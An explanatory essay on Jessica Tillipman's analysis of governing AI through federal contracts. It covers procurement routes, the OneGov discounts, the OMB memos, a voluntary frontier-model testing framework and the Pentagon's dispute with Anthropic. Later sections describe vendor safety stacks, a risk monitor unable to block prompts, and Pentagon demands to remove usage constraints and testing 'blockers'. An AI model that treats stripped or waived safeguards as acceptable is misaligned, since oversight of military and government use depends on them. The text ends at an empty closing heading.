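# Jessica Tillipman on governing AI through federal contracts

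## What does Tillipman argue, and how does the US government buy AI?

Jessica Tillipman is an American legal scholar and an associate dean at the George Washington University Law School. She specializes in government procurement law, the rules on how public agencies buy things. GW Law's profile, *Jessica Tillipman*, lists her fields as the governance of AI in government contracting, procurement fraud, and anti-corruption and compliance. She writes for specialists in the Public Contract Law Journal and the Government Contractor, and for a general audience on the legal site Lawfare.

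Tillipman's argument about AI starts from the fact that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, even though federal agencies are buying AI fast. Contracts between the government and individual vendors, rather than statutes or general regulations, increasingly set the rules for what a vendor may do with government data, who may inspect the system and what the government may use it for. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls this regulation by contract and judges it "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

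Her reasons are mostly about how contracts differ from statutes. Legislators debate a statute in public and it applies to everyone until they change it, whereas a contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can rewrite it between themselves. Tillipman wrote the essay about the military, days after the Pentagon broke with the AI company Anthropic and signed with its rival OpenAI, but she makes the same complaint about civilian agencies. She thinks Congress and the courts should settle questions about surveillance and lethal force, and she does not propose procurement as a replacement for legislation. Contracts have the narrower purpose of protecting the government as a customer, and she thinks they do that badly too.

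### Five ways to buy a model

How badly depends a good deal on how the agency bought the system. The main rulebook for federal contracts is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), but it contains several procedures, and some purchases fall outside it. Tillipman went through the common routes in March 2026 in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

The federal government buys most of its AI through commercial acquisition, under FAR Part 12. Agencies buy what the market already sells, largely on the seller's customary terms. Negotiations therefore start from the vendor's standard conditions, including its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. The agency can ask for more, but the vendor has to agree and will often want more money.

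An agency can acquire AI without a separate purchase by switching on a feature, such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, in office software it already has under contract. That existing agreement then governs the AI. The agency would have to reopen the whole deal to change the AI terms, so the vendor's default terms usually stay in place.

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main civilian purchasing agency, also runs a catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA negotiates a master agreement with each vendor, and other agencies order from it. They inherit whatever GSA accepted and have little authority to alter it. (GSA has since written a standard AI clause, in force from October 2026, to fix some of these terms in advance.)

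Negotiated procurement, under FAR Part 15, gives an agency the most room within the FAR to write its own terms on data, transparency and use. But it is slow and requires a lot of procedure, so agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

Agencies can also use other transactions (OTs), which are agreements outside the FAR for research, prototypes and some production. The parties negotiate the terms, so an agency can secure very broad rights and a vendor can add restrictions. In 2025, the Defense Department used OTs for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

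For example, an agency using AI to help decide which regulations to repeal might want audit logs, which record what users typed into the system, what it returned and which version of the model produced the response. In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem describe one AI tool used for this purpose, SweetREX, which ran mainly on Google's Gemini and reviewed more than a thousand sections of the housing department's rules. Staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain why in writing.

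Under Part 12, the agency first has to find out whether the vendor's ordinary business customers get such logs. If they do, the agency should get them too. Otherwise, it is asking for something outside customary commercial practice, and the vendor can refuse or charge for it. The agency cannot easily insist. Tillipman (2026) explains in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that the FAR generally restricts terms that conflict with commercial custom unless a statute requires them or the agency obtains a waiver. Under Part 15, the agency can require the logs in its solicitation, and a bidder who won't supply them risks losing the award.

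Goodwin and Salem conclude that agencies generally cannot buy a model under Part 12 and also meet their legal duty to explain how they make rules. That is probably too strong, because a vendor can agree to provide the logs, and Tillipman notes that the government can insist on broader rights to commercial software than the public licence gives. But Part 12 makes the logs harder to get, and an agency in a hurry is likely to buy the model without them.

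### What "Buying Blind" adds

Tillipman works through the consequences in *Buying Blind*, a 2026 article in the Public Contract Law Journal. According to GW TAI (2026), a George Washington University programme on trustworthy AI, she first studied AI as a tool for reducing risk in procurement. She changed course after finding cases of people exploiting AI, and after US policy shifted.

Tillipman argues that the government buys AI without adequate transparency, audit rights or testing requirements. Without transparency, an agency doesn't know what it is buying. Without testing, it can't check the vendor's claims before relying on them, and without audit rights, it can't work out later what went wrong. AI systems are already opaque, and commercial terms that give the government few rights make them more so. As use spreads, flaws in the purchase start to cause problems in operation.

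Tillipman treats this as a corruption risk, not just bad buying. She argues that AI worsens the familiar corruption risks of procurement and creates new ones that existing oversight cannot handle. For example, suppose an agency uses an AI tool to help rank bids but has no logs and no right to test the tool. If an investigator later finds that one company kept winning, they have no good way to tell whether the tool was rigged or just worked poorly.

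Her recommendations put the most feasible measures first. She also rejects the premise she sees behind current federal policy, that governance gets in the way of innovation. She argues that oversight keeps markets fair and that agencies won't rely on AI for long without trust in it. But agencies need staff to exercise their contractual rights, and in *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), Tillipman describes an acquisition workforce depleted by retirements, buyouts and layoffs.

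In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) counted protective terms in state, not federal, AI contracts. They classified 3,771 provisions from 215 contracts in Utah, California and Florida. Boilerplate, such as indemnification clauses, made up 77% of the provisions. Transparency provisions, including audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3%, cybersecurity provisions 3.0%, and fairness and accountability provisions 2.4%.

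The 5.3% is about 200 provisions, or slightly fewer than one per contract. That is few, but a percentage of provisions is a rough measure. One well-drafted audit clause may be all a contract needs, and a long contract full of boilerplate will have a low percentage even if it includes one. The three states, one of them chosen because it initiated many multi-state agreements, also don't represent the federal government.

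In the study's older set of more than 600 state contracts, over four in five went through a cooperative platform, where one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. Weak terms spread this way, much as they can through a GSA master agreement, which is the study's one close federal parallel. Kim and Kesari are more hopeful than Tillipman, however. They see contract language as an underused tool that states could improve without waiting for new AI legislation.

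### The cost of nearly free AI

Bargaining power also depends on timing, the subject of Tillipman's *Twenty-Five Cent AI* (Government Contractor, 2026). Under a programme called OneGov, GSA has arranged for agencies to get leading AI products at token prices, as low as $0.47 to $1 per agency according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools.

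Tillipman treats these prices as loss leaders. The FAR's term for this is "buying-in," which means bidding below cost to get the work and expecting to recover the money later. With AI, the company can recover it simply because staff build the tool into their routines while the price is low and stop maintaining other ways of doing the job. The agency may then find it painful to leave even if it can export its files. Tillipman calls this behavioral lock-in and says she "would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account.

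An agency should therefore settle the exit terms and the later price before its staff depend on the product. Tillipman wants binding prices after the promotion ends, limits on pilots, some tracking of how dependent an agency has become, and public disclosure of the full terms. Three popular deals, for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, were due to expire on 30 September 2026. About a month earlier, FedScoop found little public information about renewal. A reseller's page for Gemini said customers would have to renew at a per-user price but didn't state the price, and the page for Claude gave only the expiry date.

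GSA sees the leverage differently. Laura Stanton, who was running its acquisition service, argued that fragmented purchasing wastes the government's buying power and that OneGov had saved $1.6 billion. A single buyer for the whole government should get better terms than dozens of agencies bargaining separately. But Stanton gave that figure while the discounts were still running, so it doesn't address Tillipman's worry about the second contract.

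### What the White House tells agencies to ask for

On paper, agencies must already seek much of what Tillipman finds missing. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees management across the executive branch, issued two memoranda. The White House (2025) presented them as a fix for "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", but they also contain a fair number of governance requirements.

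Memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor performance, train operators, maintain human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a human review and an appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements and limited pilots are exempt. An agency that cannot see the model or its code may test the system by querying it and observing its outputs, so the Office of Management and Budget evidently expected agencies to buy some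 systems they could not inspect.

M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), deals with the purchase. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, as well as later renewals. Agencies must include terms that

- permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government inputs and outputs without the agency's consent;
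- reduce lock-in, for example through portable data and models and transparent pricing;
- let the agency test and monitor the system regularly, using evaluation data the vendor should not be able to see.

That is nearly a list of the protections Tillipman says are missing. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces the memoranda's approach back to the first Trump administration, which had already set risk-based principles and told agencies to keep inventories. This continuity makes it hard to say that oversight has simply been dismantled.

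OMB's instructions bind agencies and apply to a vendor only once an agency gets them into the contract, which can be difficult. Goodwin and Salem point out that an agency buying under Part 12 is asking for special terms through a procedure designed to avoid them. M-25-22 also excludes national security systems and common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. An assistant added to an office suite may be a borderline case.

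Agencies don't always follow the instructions either. Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026) reports that an inspector general found the Department of Veterans Affairs had failed to classify its chatbot, VA GPT, as high-impact. The department's leaders had likened chat tools to a search engine. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that officials at four agencies, including GSA, were not prepared to share lessons from AI purchases through a common repository, because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect any.

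### Why a buyer makes a poor regulator

Better drafting and more compliant agencies might fix some of this. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar who used the phrase "regulation by contract" about the United Kingdom in 2024, thinks the problem is more fundamental. British policy expects public buyers to turn broad principles such as fairness and accountability into contract terms. He calls the belief that this will work a "regulatory hallucination" because it is plausible but wrong. Orla Lynskey, reviewing his article in Jotwell, highlights two assumptions he attacks.

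One is that a purchasing office can discipline both the vendor and the department that will use the system. But the purchasing office acts as that department's agent, so it is badly placed to police the department, especially from inside the same organisation. Procurement law also applies mostly before the contract is signed, while the department and the vendor go on shaping the system together for years afterwards.

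The other assumption, that the state writes the rules and the vendor follows them, doesn't hold where detailed public guidance is lacking. If a contract demands "fairness", for example, the vendor has to turn the word into tests and thresholds, using industry standards or its own preferences. Rubenstein makes the related point in *Federal Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* that when the US government buys AI, it is often buying the policy choices of the people who designed it.

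Lynskey thinks the argument carries over to other countries, and most of it fits the American case. GSA is separate from most of the agencies that use what it buys, which eases the problem of self-policing a little, but it still exists to serve them. Tillipman argues that the commercial routes leave the government too weak to negotiate the terms it needs. Sanchez-Graells would expect trouble even if the government got those terms, because the buyer has little reason to enforce them against its own side. He would give the task to an independent regulator with the power to set mandatory requirements and authorise each deployment.

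## How can federal purchasing bind AI companies without a statute regulating them?

A purchasing office can have a lot of power over the companies that sell to it, even if it is badly placed to police its own colleagues. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) explains how that power could make a voluntary AI policy compulsory. Her example is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

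The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models cross it. Those are "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can

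- ask whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, whose early access should help them protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before a model's release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The legal site Just Security points out that the developer and the government might never agree to release the model more widely.

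The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Technology executives had worried about such requirements. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and others. Trump signed the order twelve days later, with the access period cut from 90 days to 30.

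The executive order's disclaimer states only that the section containing it does not create a power to impose compulsory licensing. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, reads it more broadly, as a bar on compulsory licensing. Agencies keep the powers they already have, including deciding what they buy and on what terms. Tillipman therefore thinks the disclaimer can be made sincerely and companies can still have little choice.

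### A customer that also writes the rules

Tillipman describes the federal government as the largest buyer, the rule writer and the gatekeeper at once. An ordinary customer, such as a bank that spends heavily on software, can press a supplier for better terms or take its business elsewhere, but it can't write the rules that other customers buy under or shut the supplier out of a whole market. The government can do both within its own market.

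The main AI developers were already federal suppliers and wanted more business. They had also just seen the government tell agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a contract dispute, though a court later temporarily blocked that instruction. Within days of Trump signing his order, OpenAI promised early access to its covered models and Anthropic praised the order.

That doesn't prove that purchasing power was the reason. Tillipman notes that companies that take part get to help write the framework, and that joining a voluntary scheme gives them a good argument against a mandatory one. Her point is more that contractors lobby and sue over terms but rarely give up government business.

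### From preference to requirement

Congress can change an industry with a law that covers only what the government buys. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other large customers began asking for the same documents. Many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than separate federal and commercial versions. No comparable statute supports the frontier model framework.

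The president can do something similar without Congress. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB implemented it in December through memorandum M-26-04, which tells agencies they must require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from the large language models they buy. Roughly, a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty, and its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgments that users can't see or haven't asked for. Vendors must also supply documents about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025).

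On 8 May 2026 the Energy Department turned this into a contract clause. Its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. The department treats compliance as "material" to eligibility and payment, and may terminate a contract over a breach. Officers should also add the clause to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest when they extend them.

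The process took less than ten months. The letter still has more gaps in coverage than a general law, because it does not apply to national security systems or, for now, to the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

Trump used a blunter threat in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defence and intelligence agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The instruction also covers subcontractors, and exceptions can last no more than a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment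 of AI* (2026) tells contractors to expect these policies to become contract requirements.

An agency can also start informally with a single purchase, by making participation in the frontier model framework one of the criteria for awarding the contract. A contracting officer can also consider participation, where relevant, when judging whether a company is "responsible", which in procurement means able and reliable enough to do the work.

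Such a criterion can be a pass/fail floor or a scoring advantage. A bidder that misses the floor is disqualified, while one without the advantage can still compete but gets fewer points. Suppose an agency awards 10 of its 100 technical points to companies that have put their model through the government's evaluation. If two companies offer similar tools at similar prices, the one that took part wins. The loser will probably take part before the next competition. After a few rounds, nearly every serious bidder has done so, and the 10 points no longer affect who wins. The agency can then make participation a condition of bidding without losing many competitors, even though no one has ordered developers to take part.

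Tillipman expects agencies to move this way because most of them can't test a frontier model's cyber capabilities themselves, and no official wants to have picked the model behind a major incident. Covered status is closer to a warning that a model needs special handling than a seal of approval, but a developer can still reassure a nervous buyer by showing that its model has gone through the process.

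Cybersecurity offers two precedents. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began as OMB guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services. In practice, cloud companies soon needed FedRAMP approval to sell to the government, and Congress later wrote the programme into law. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. Companies that handle such information may now need a particular certification level to win a defence contract.

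These are decent precedents, but they also show that the process can be slow and negotiable. Contractors got the Pentagon to narrow CMMC and delayed it for years. Tillipman chose two programmes that became requirements, and it would help to know how many federal frameworks never did.

### How a duty reaches a company with no federal contract

Suppose a ten-person firm sells a tool that summarises long documents. The tool sends each document to a large developer's model through an API, a paid connection between the two companies' software. An IT contractor wants to include the tool in a service it is selling to the Energy Department.

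The contractor first has to work out whether the department's clause applies. It probably does if the service mainly summarises documents, because AI is then a predominant function, but it may not if the tool is a small extra in a large help-desk contract. The Department of Energy also keeps OMB's exception for common commercial products.

If the clause applies, the contractor must put it in its subcontracts, and subcontractors at every tier must do the same. The ten-person firm has to promise that a model it didn't build is truthful and neutral, so it will want the same promise from the developer. Lawyers could argue over whether a company selling ordinary API access counts as a subcontractor, but the firm has good reason to ask for the promise either way, because otherwise it carries the risk alone.

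Checking the promise is much harder than making it. The firm can give the tool pairs of documents that differ only in, say, the political party they mention, and compare the summaries. But only the developer knows how it trained the model, what hidden instructions it added and when it plans to change them. The developer is therefore best able to verify compliance, but it has no contract with the government. The contractor probably knows less than the firm, and the department may know only what the contractor passes on.

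Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but an honest mistake shouldn't be enough. The contractor could be liable if it certifies that the tool complies after ignoring test results that suggest otherwise. The firm could also be liable if it knowingly gave the contractor false assurances that led to the claim.

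The government would also have to show that the falsehood was material to payment. The Energy Department's label helps show this, but the Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a label isn't conclusive.

Tillipman expects this exposure to make contractors demand audit cooperation, incident reports and limits on training with government data from their own suppliers, including model developers. That seems right for large contractors, but a ten-person firm is unlikely to get special terms from a large developer. The firm may have to accept the standard agreement and the risk, or give up the federal work. The developer is more likely to listen to a cloud company or a big integrator, a contractor that combines other companies' products into one system.

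### Is the government a big enough customer?

In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a summary of their research for Brookings, Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026) report that federal AI obligations, the money agencies have committed, rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, and the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the 2026 figure.

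But the federal government is still a small part of the AI market. The same researchers cite a forecast of about $2.5 trillion in worldwide AI spending in 2026, and the $7.2 billion in federal obligations is about 0.3% of that. Much of the worldwide spending goes to infrastructure. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), Denford, Dawson and Desouza put software at about 18%, or roughly $450 billion, and federal obligations would be less than 2% of even that amount.

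Estimates of federal AI spending also vary with the method. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) counted $5.6 billion in obligations over those three years, with growth of only 6%.

A better test would compare each developer's federal income with its commercial revenue. The federal totals don't show that income, because much of the money goes to other companies first. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the dominant vendors, none of which is a leading model developer. The developers' best-known direct deals are the Defense Department's 2025 agreements and the OneGov offers, which are small by the developers' standards.

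So the government's spending alone probably gives it limited power over the leading developers. It has more power over integrators that depend on federal work, and those companies buy from the developers. The government can also write rules and exclude suppliers regardless of its share of sales.

Tillipman leaves open whether the leading companies will accept demanding terms for such a small part of their business. Their willingness to sell for a dollar suggests that they want a foothold in government for reasons beyond this year's revenue, but it doesn't show what terms they would accept to keep it.

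### A standard outsiders cannot read

If the framework becomes a requirement, companies will have to meet a standard they may not be able to see. Tillipman points out that the NSA director can designate a model even if its developer hasn't asked. Officials share assessments "as appropriate", so a developer can't insist on seeing one. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. A losing bidder could still challenge a solicitation or the way an agency scored its bid, but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them.

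She accepts that the test questions should stay secret, because developers would quickly game a published test. But she objects to hiding the standard itself and to leaving companies no meaningful way to contest a designation.

The government already had a more open way to test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, and its predecessor have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under publicly announced agreements since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and by then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its results while they implemented the order.

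Tillipman would put CAISI in charge of the public standard. CAISI would publish a common testing method, and accredited outside organisations would test with it. The NSA would supply classified threat information in a confidential annex but would no longer control the designation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't rely on developers' money, do the assessments. Security agencies would still make the final decision, so this would be a smaller change than Tillipman's.

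Putting CAISI at the centre, with early access to every powerful model, would make it an obvious target for thieves and for lobbying by the companies it tests. Tillipman proposes centralising the standards but spreading the testing among several organisations. Companies would find several testers harder to capture than one office, but each organisation that handles an unreleased model is another place to steal it from.

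CAISI also lacks the resources and statutory backing for the job. Tillipman says Congress should therefore provide them, so her remedy depends on Congress, which has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

### What has happened since August

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through it with invited companies the next day. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and appeared likely to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

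This could matter a good deal if agencies start awarding points for participation, because a company whose tool runs on an open model might be unable to earn them, however good the tool is. Nolan (2026) reported critics' fears that the government was quietly giving some companies a head start in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

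The White House still hadn't released it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). It is unclear whether any agency has used it in a solicitation. A bidder who wasn't at the August meetings would struggle to understand a reference to it.

The government has also controlled releases by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both treat these steps together as de facto licensing.

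Tillipman was right to doubt that "voluntary" would stay voluntary, but these cases don't show that procurement was the cause. Export controls can bind a developer that has no interest in federal business, and they can take effect much faster than a new contract requirement. Purchasing may matter more for integrators and small firms further down the supply chain. Anthropic and OpenAI probably had a more pressing reason to cooperate that summer, which was that the government could take a model off the market.

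## Can a contract limit what the military does with AI?

A vendor can also use contract terms to bar the government from using its model for certain purposes. Anthropic tried this with the Defense Department, which responded in early 2026 by excluding the company as a security risk.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave these customers a looser usage policy than its commercial one. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford points out that the Trump administration accepted those restrictions when it signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025.

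That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy. In a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that standard the government may use an AI system for any purpose the law permits, whatever the vendor's policy says. Tillipman traces the conflict to this memo, but by the court's account the department had made its demand a few months earlier, so the memo probably intensified an existing dispute.

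Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but asked to keep two, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that legislators had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential.

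Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal finding on 3 March. The next day, his under secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract that they were "very close here".

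OpenAI had reached its own deal with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said the deal protected both of Anthropic's red lines and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. Users organised a boycott, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic. On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

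### Oversight as an obstacle

Hegseth's memo covers much more than usage policies. He wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing, security authorisations and contracting among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

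In *Governance as a "Blocker"*, Tillipman objects that Hegseth's memo treats speed and oversight as a direct trade-off and turns testing from the baseline into an exception that officials have to negotiate. She also told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo allows waivers without mentioning compensating controls, such as closer monitoring of a system whose test was waived.

Tillipman thinks "any lawful use" shifts responsibility for managing risk from the vendor to the government. If a vendor can no longer rule out uses that its model handles badly, the department has to discover those weaknesses itself, which takes experienced staff. She also criticizes Hegseth for making "model objectivity" a main criterion for choosing a model without telling contracting officers how to judge it. He did give officials 90 days to develop benchmarks, so that gap may have been temporary.

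Hegseth's concern about speed is reasonable, because a model that waits a year for approval may be badly out of date when it arrives. Tillipman worries that he gave officials more power to waive safeguards while the department was losing the people who could tell when a waiver was a mistake or a favour to a vendor.

### Who interprets the limits?

The contract language OpenAI published mostly ties its limits to existing law and policy. The department may not use the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other authorities. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would have ruled out its two excepted uses even if government lawyers considered them lawful.

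Tillipman thinks the main difference is who interprets the limit. Under OpenAI's wording, the government decides what the law allows and acts accordingly, and the vendor can object afterwards.

The department also writes some of the policies that limit it. If it revised its directive on autonomous weapons so that a certain drone no longer needed human control, OpenAI's restriction would no longer cover that drone, unless the contract tied the restriction to the old version. OpenAI says the contract does this by referring to laws and policies "as they exist today".

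In her Washington Technology article, Tillipman finds only limited support for this claim. The published text cites the weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a fixed version, but OpenAI hasn't published the language that would settle the question. The years given for the surveillance statutes are weak evidence, because they are when Congress first passed those laws, and it has since amended FISA. Hegseth had also told officials to align existing AI guidance with his memo, so a policy change was a realistic possibility.

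The contract's legal references may still be useful. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could argue that the government had broken a contract that mentions them. If the contract does freeze the standards, it could restrict the government more than future law does.

The amendment of 2 March states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". Tillipman is concerned about the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to trace a foreign suspect's contacts through a large set of location data, and the answer reveals the movements of fifty Americans. The department could say that nobody intended to watch them. Tillipman would want a definition of "domestic surveillance" that covers such foreseeable by-products, or procedures for handling them. A second new sentence closes an obvious gap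 by covering personal data that the government buys commercially, but it prohibits only "deliberate" tracking.

Anthropic's prohibitions would have left room for argument too. The military would still have decided, in the moment, when surveillance became "mass" and when a weapon was "fully" autonomous. The prohibitions would have given Anthropic a better case afterwards, but not much more control over those decisions.

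### Why remedies come late

If a vendor under an ordinary FAR contract learns that a military unit has used its model for something the contract forbids, the vendor generally has to keep performing the contract while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The claim goes first to the contracting officer, and the vendor can then appeal to a board or a court. A decision may take months or years, and the usual remedy is money.

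Money is a sensible remedy if the government has underpaid the vendor. It does little about misuse, because the vendor may have lost nothing and the people the unit spied on aren't parties to the contract.

Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an OT, and press reports suggest that the newer deals are too. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to OTs. The parties can write a similar dispute procedure into the agreement, but if they don't, the vendor has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI negotiated its deal in a few days and hasn't published those terms.

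A vendor may also supply the government through another company. Claude, for example, reached classified networks through a system run by Palantir, a defence software company. Some of the important terms may then be in the developer's contract with that company, and the developer's own agreement with the government may not determine how the military uses the model.

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. Tillipman thinks termination is a poor way to govern use, because the vendor has to withdraw the whole product, and by then the misuse has already happened. The government may also refuse to give up the product. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal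 consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out.

### Can software do better?

OpenAI relies heavily on its safety stack, which is the set of classifiers, refusals and access controls that a vendor runs around its model. These can work where contract terms don't, because a classifier checks a user's request first and the system can refuse it before any harm is done. OpenAI offers the model only through the cloud, so it can run and update these checks itself, and it says its own security-cleared staff will be involved.

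Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov, the version it made for national security users. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. A monitor scored prompts for risk but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy was therefore "a purely contractual limit".

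The department broke with Anthropic, which could not enforce its policy, and signed with OpenAI, which perhaps can enforce its own. Tillipman writes in Washington Technology that OpenAI's technical control may restrict the military more than the terms Anthropic wanted.

A safety stack also has limits. A classifier receives a request but often not the reason for it, and a request to summarise a batch of messages looks much the same whether or not the agency obtained them lawfully. OpenAI argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the device. This restriction may keep its model out of a drone, but a model in a data centre can still suggest targets, as Claude did in the Iran campaign, according to the Washington Post.

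It is also unclear what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. The contract permits use for all lawful purposes, "consistent with" operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are such a protocol. The department could reply that rules a vendor can rewrite at will are not well established. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack, but the published text doesn't say which provision prevails.

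Hegseth's memo suggests that the department would oppose contractual limits on lawful military uses of AI. It calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and Tillipman reads this as covering technical refusals as well as contract terms. Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, suggests a similar position with its policy against unapproved changes to military AI. Tillipman told Breaking Defense (2026) that the government clearly wants to be able to drop contractors more easily, and that she was waiting to see the actual clause.

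Altman seems to understand that the arrangement depends on goodwill. He told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

### Should a vendor be able to say no?

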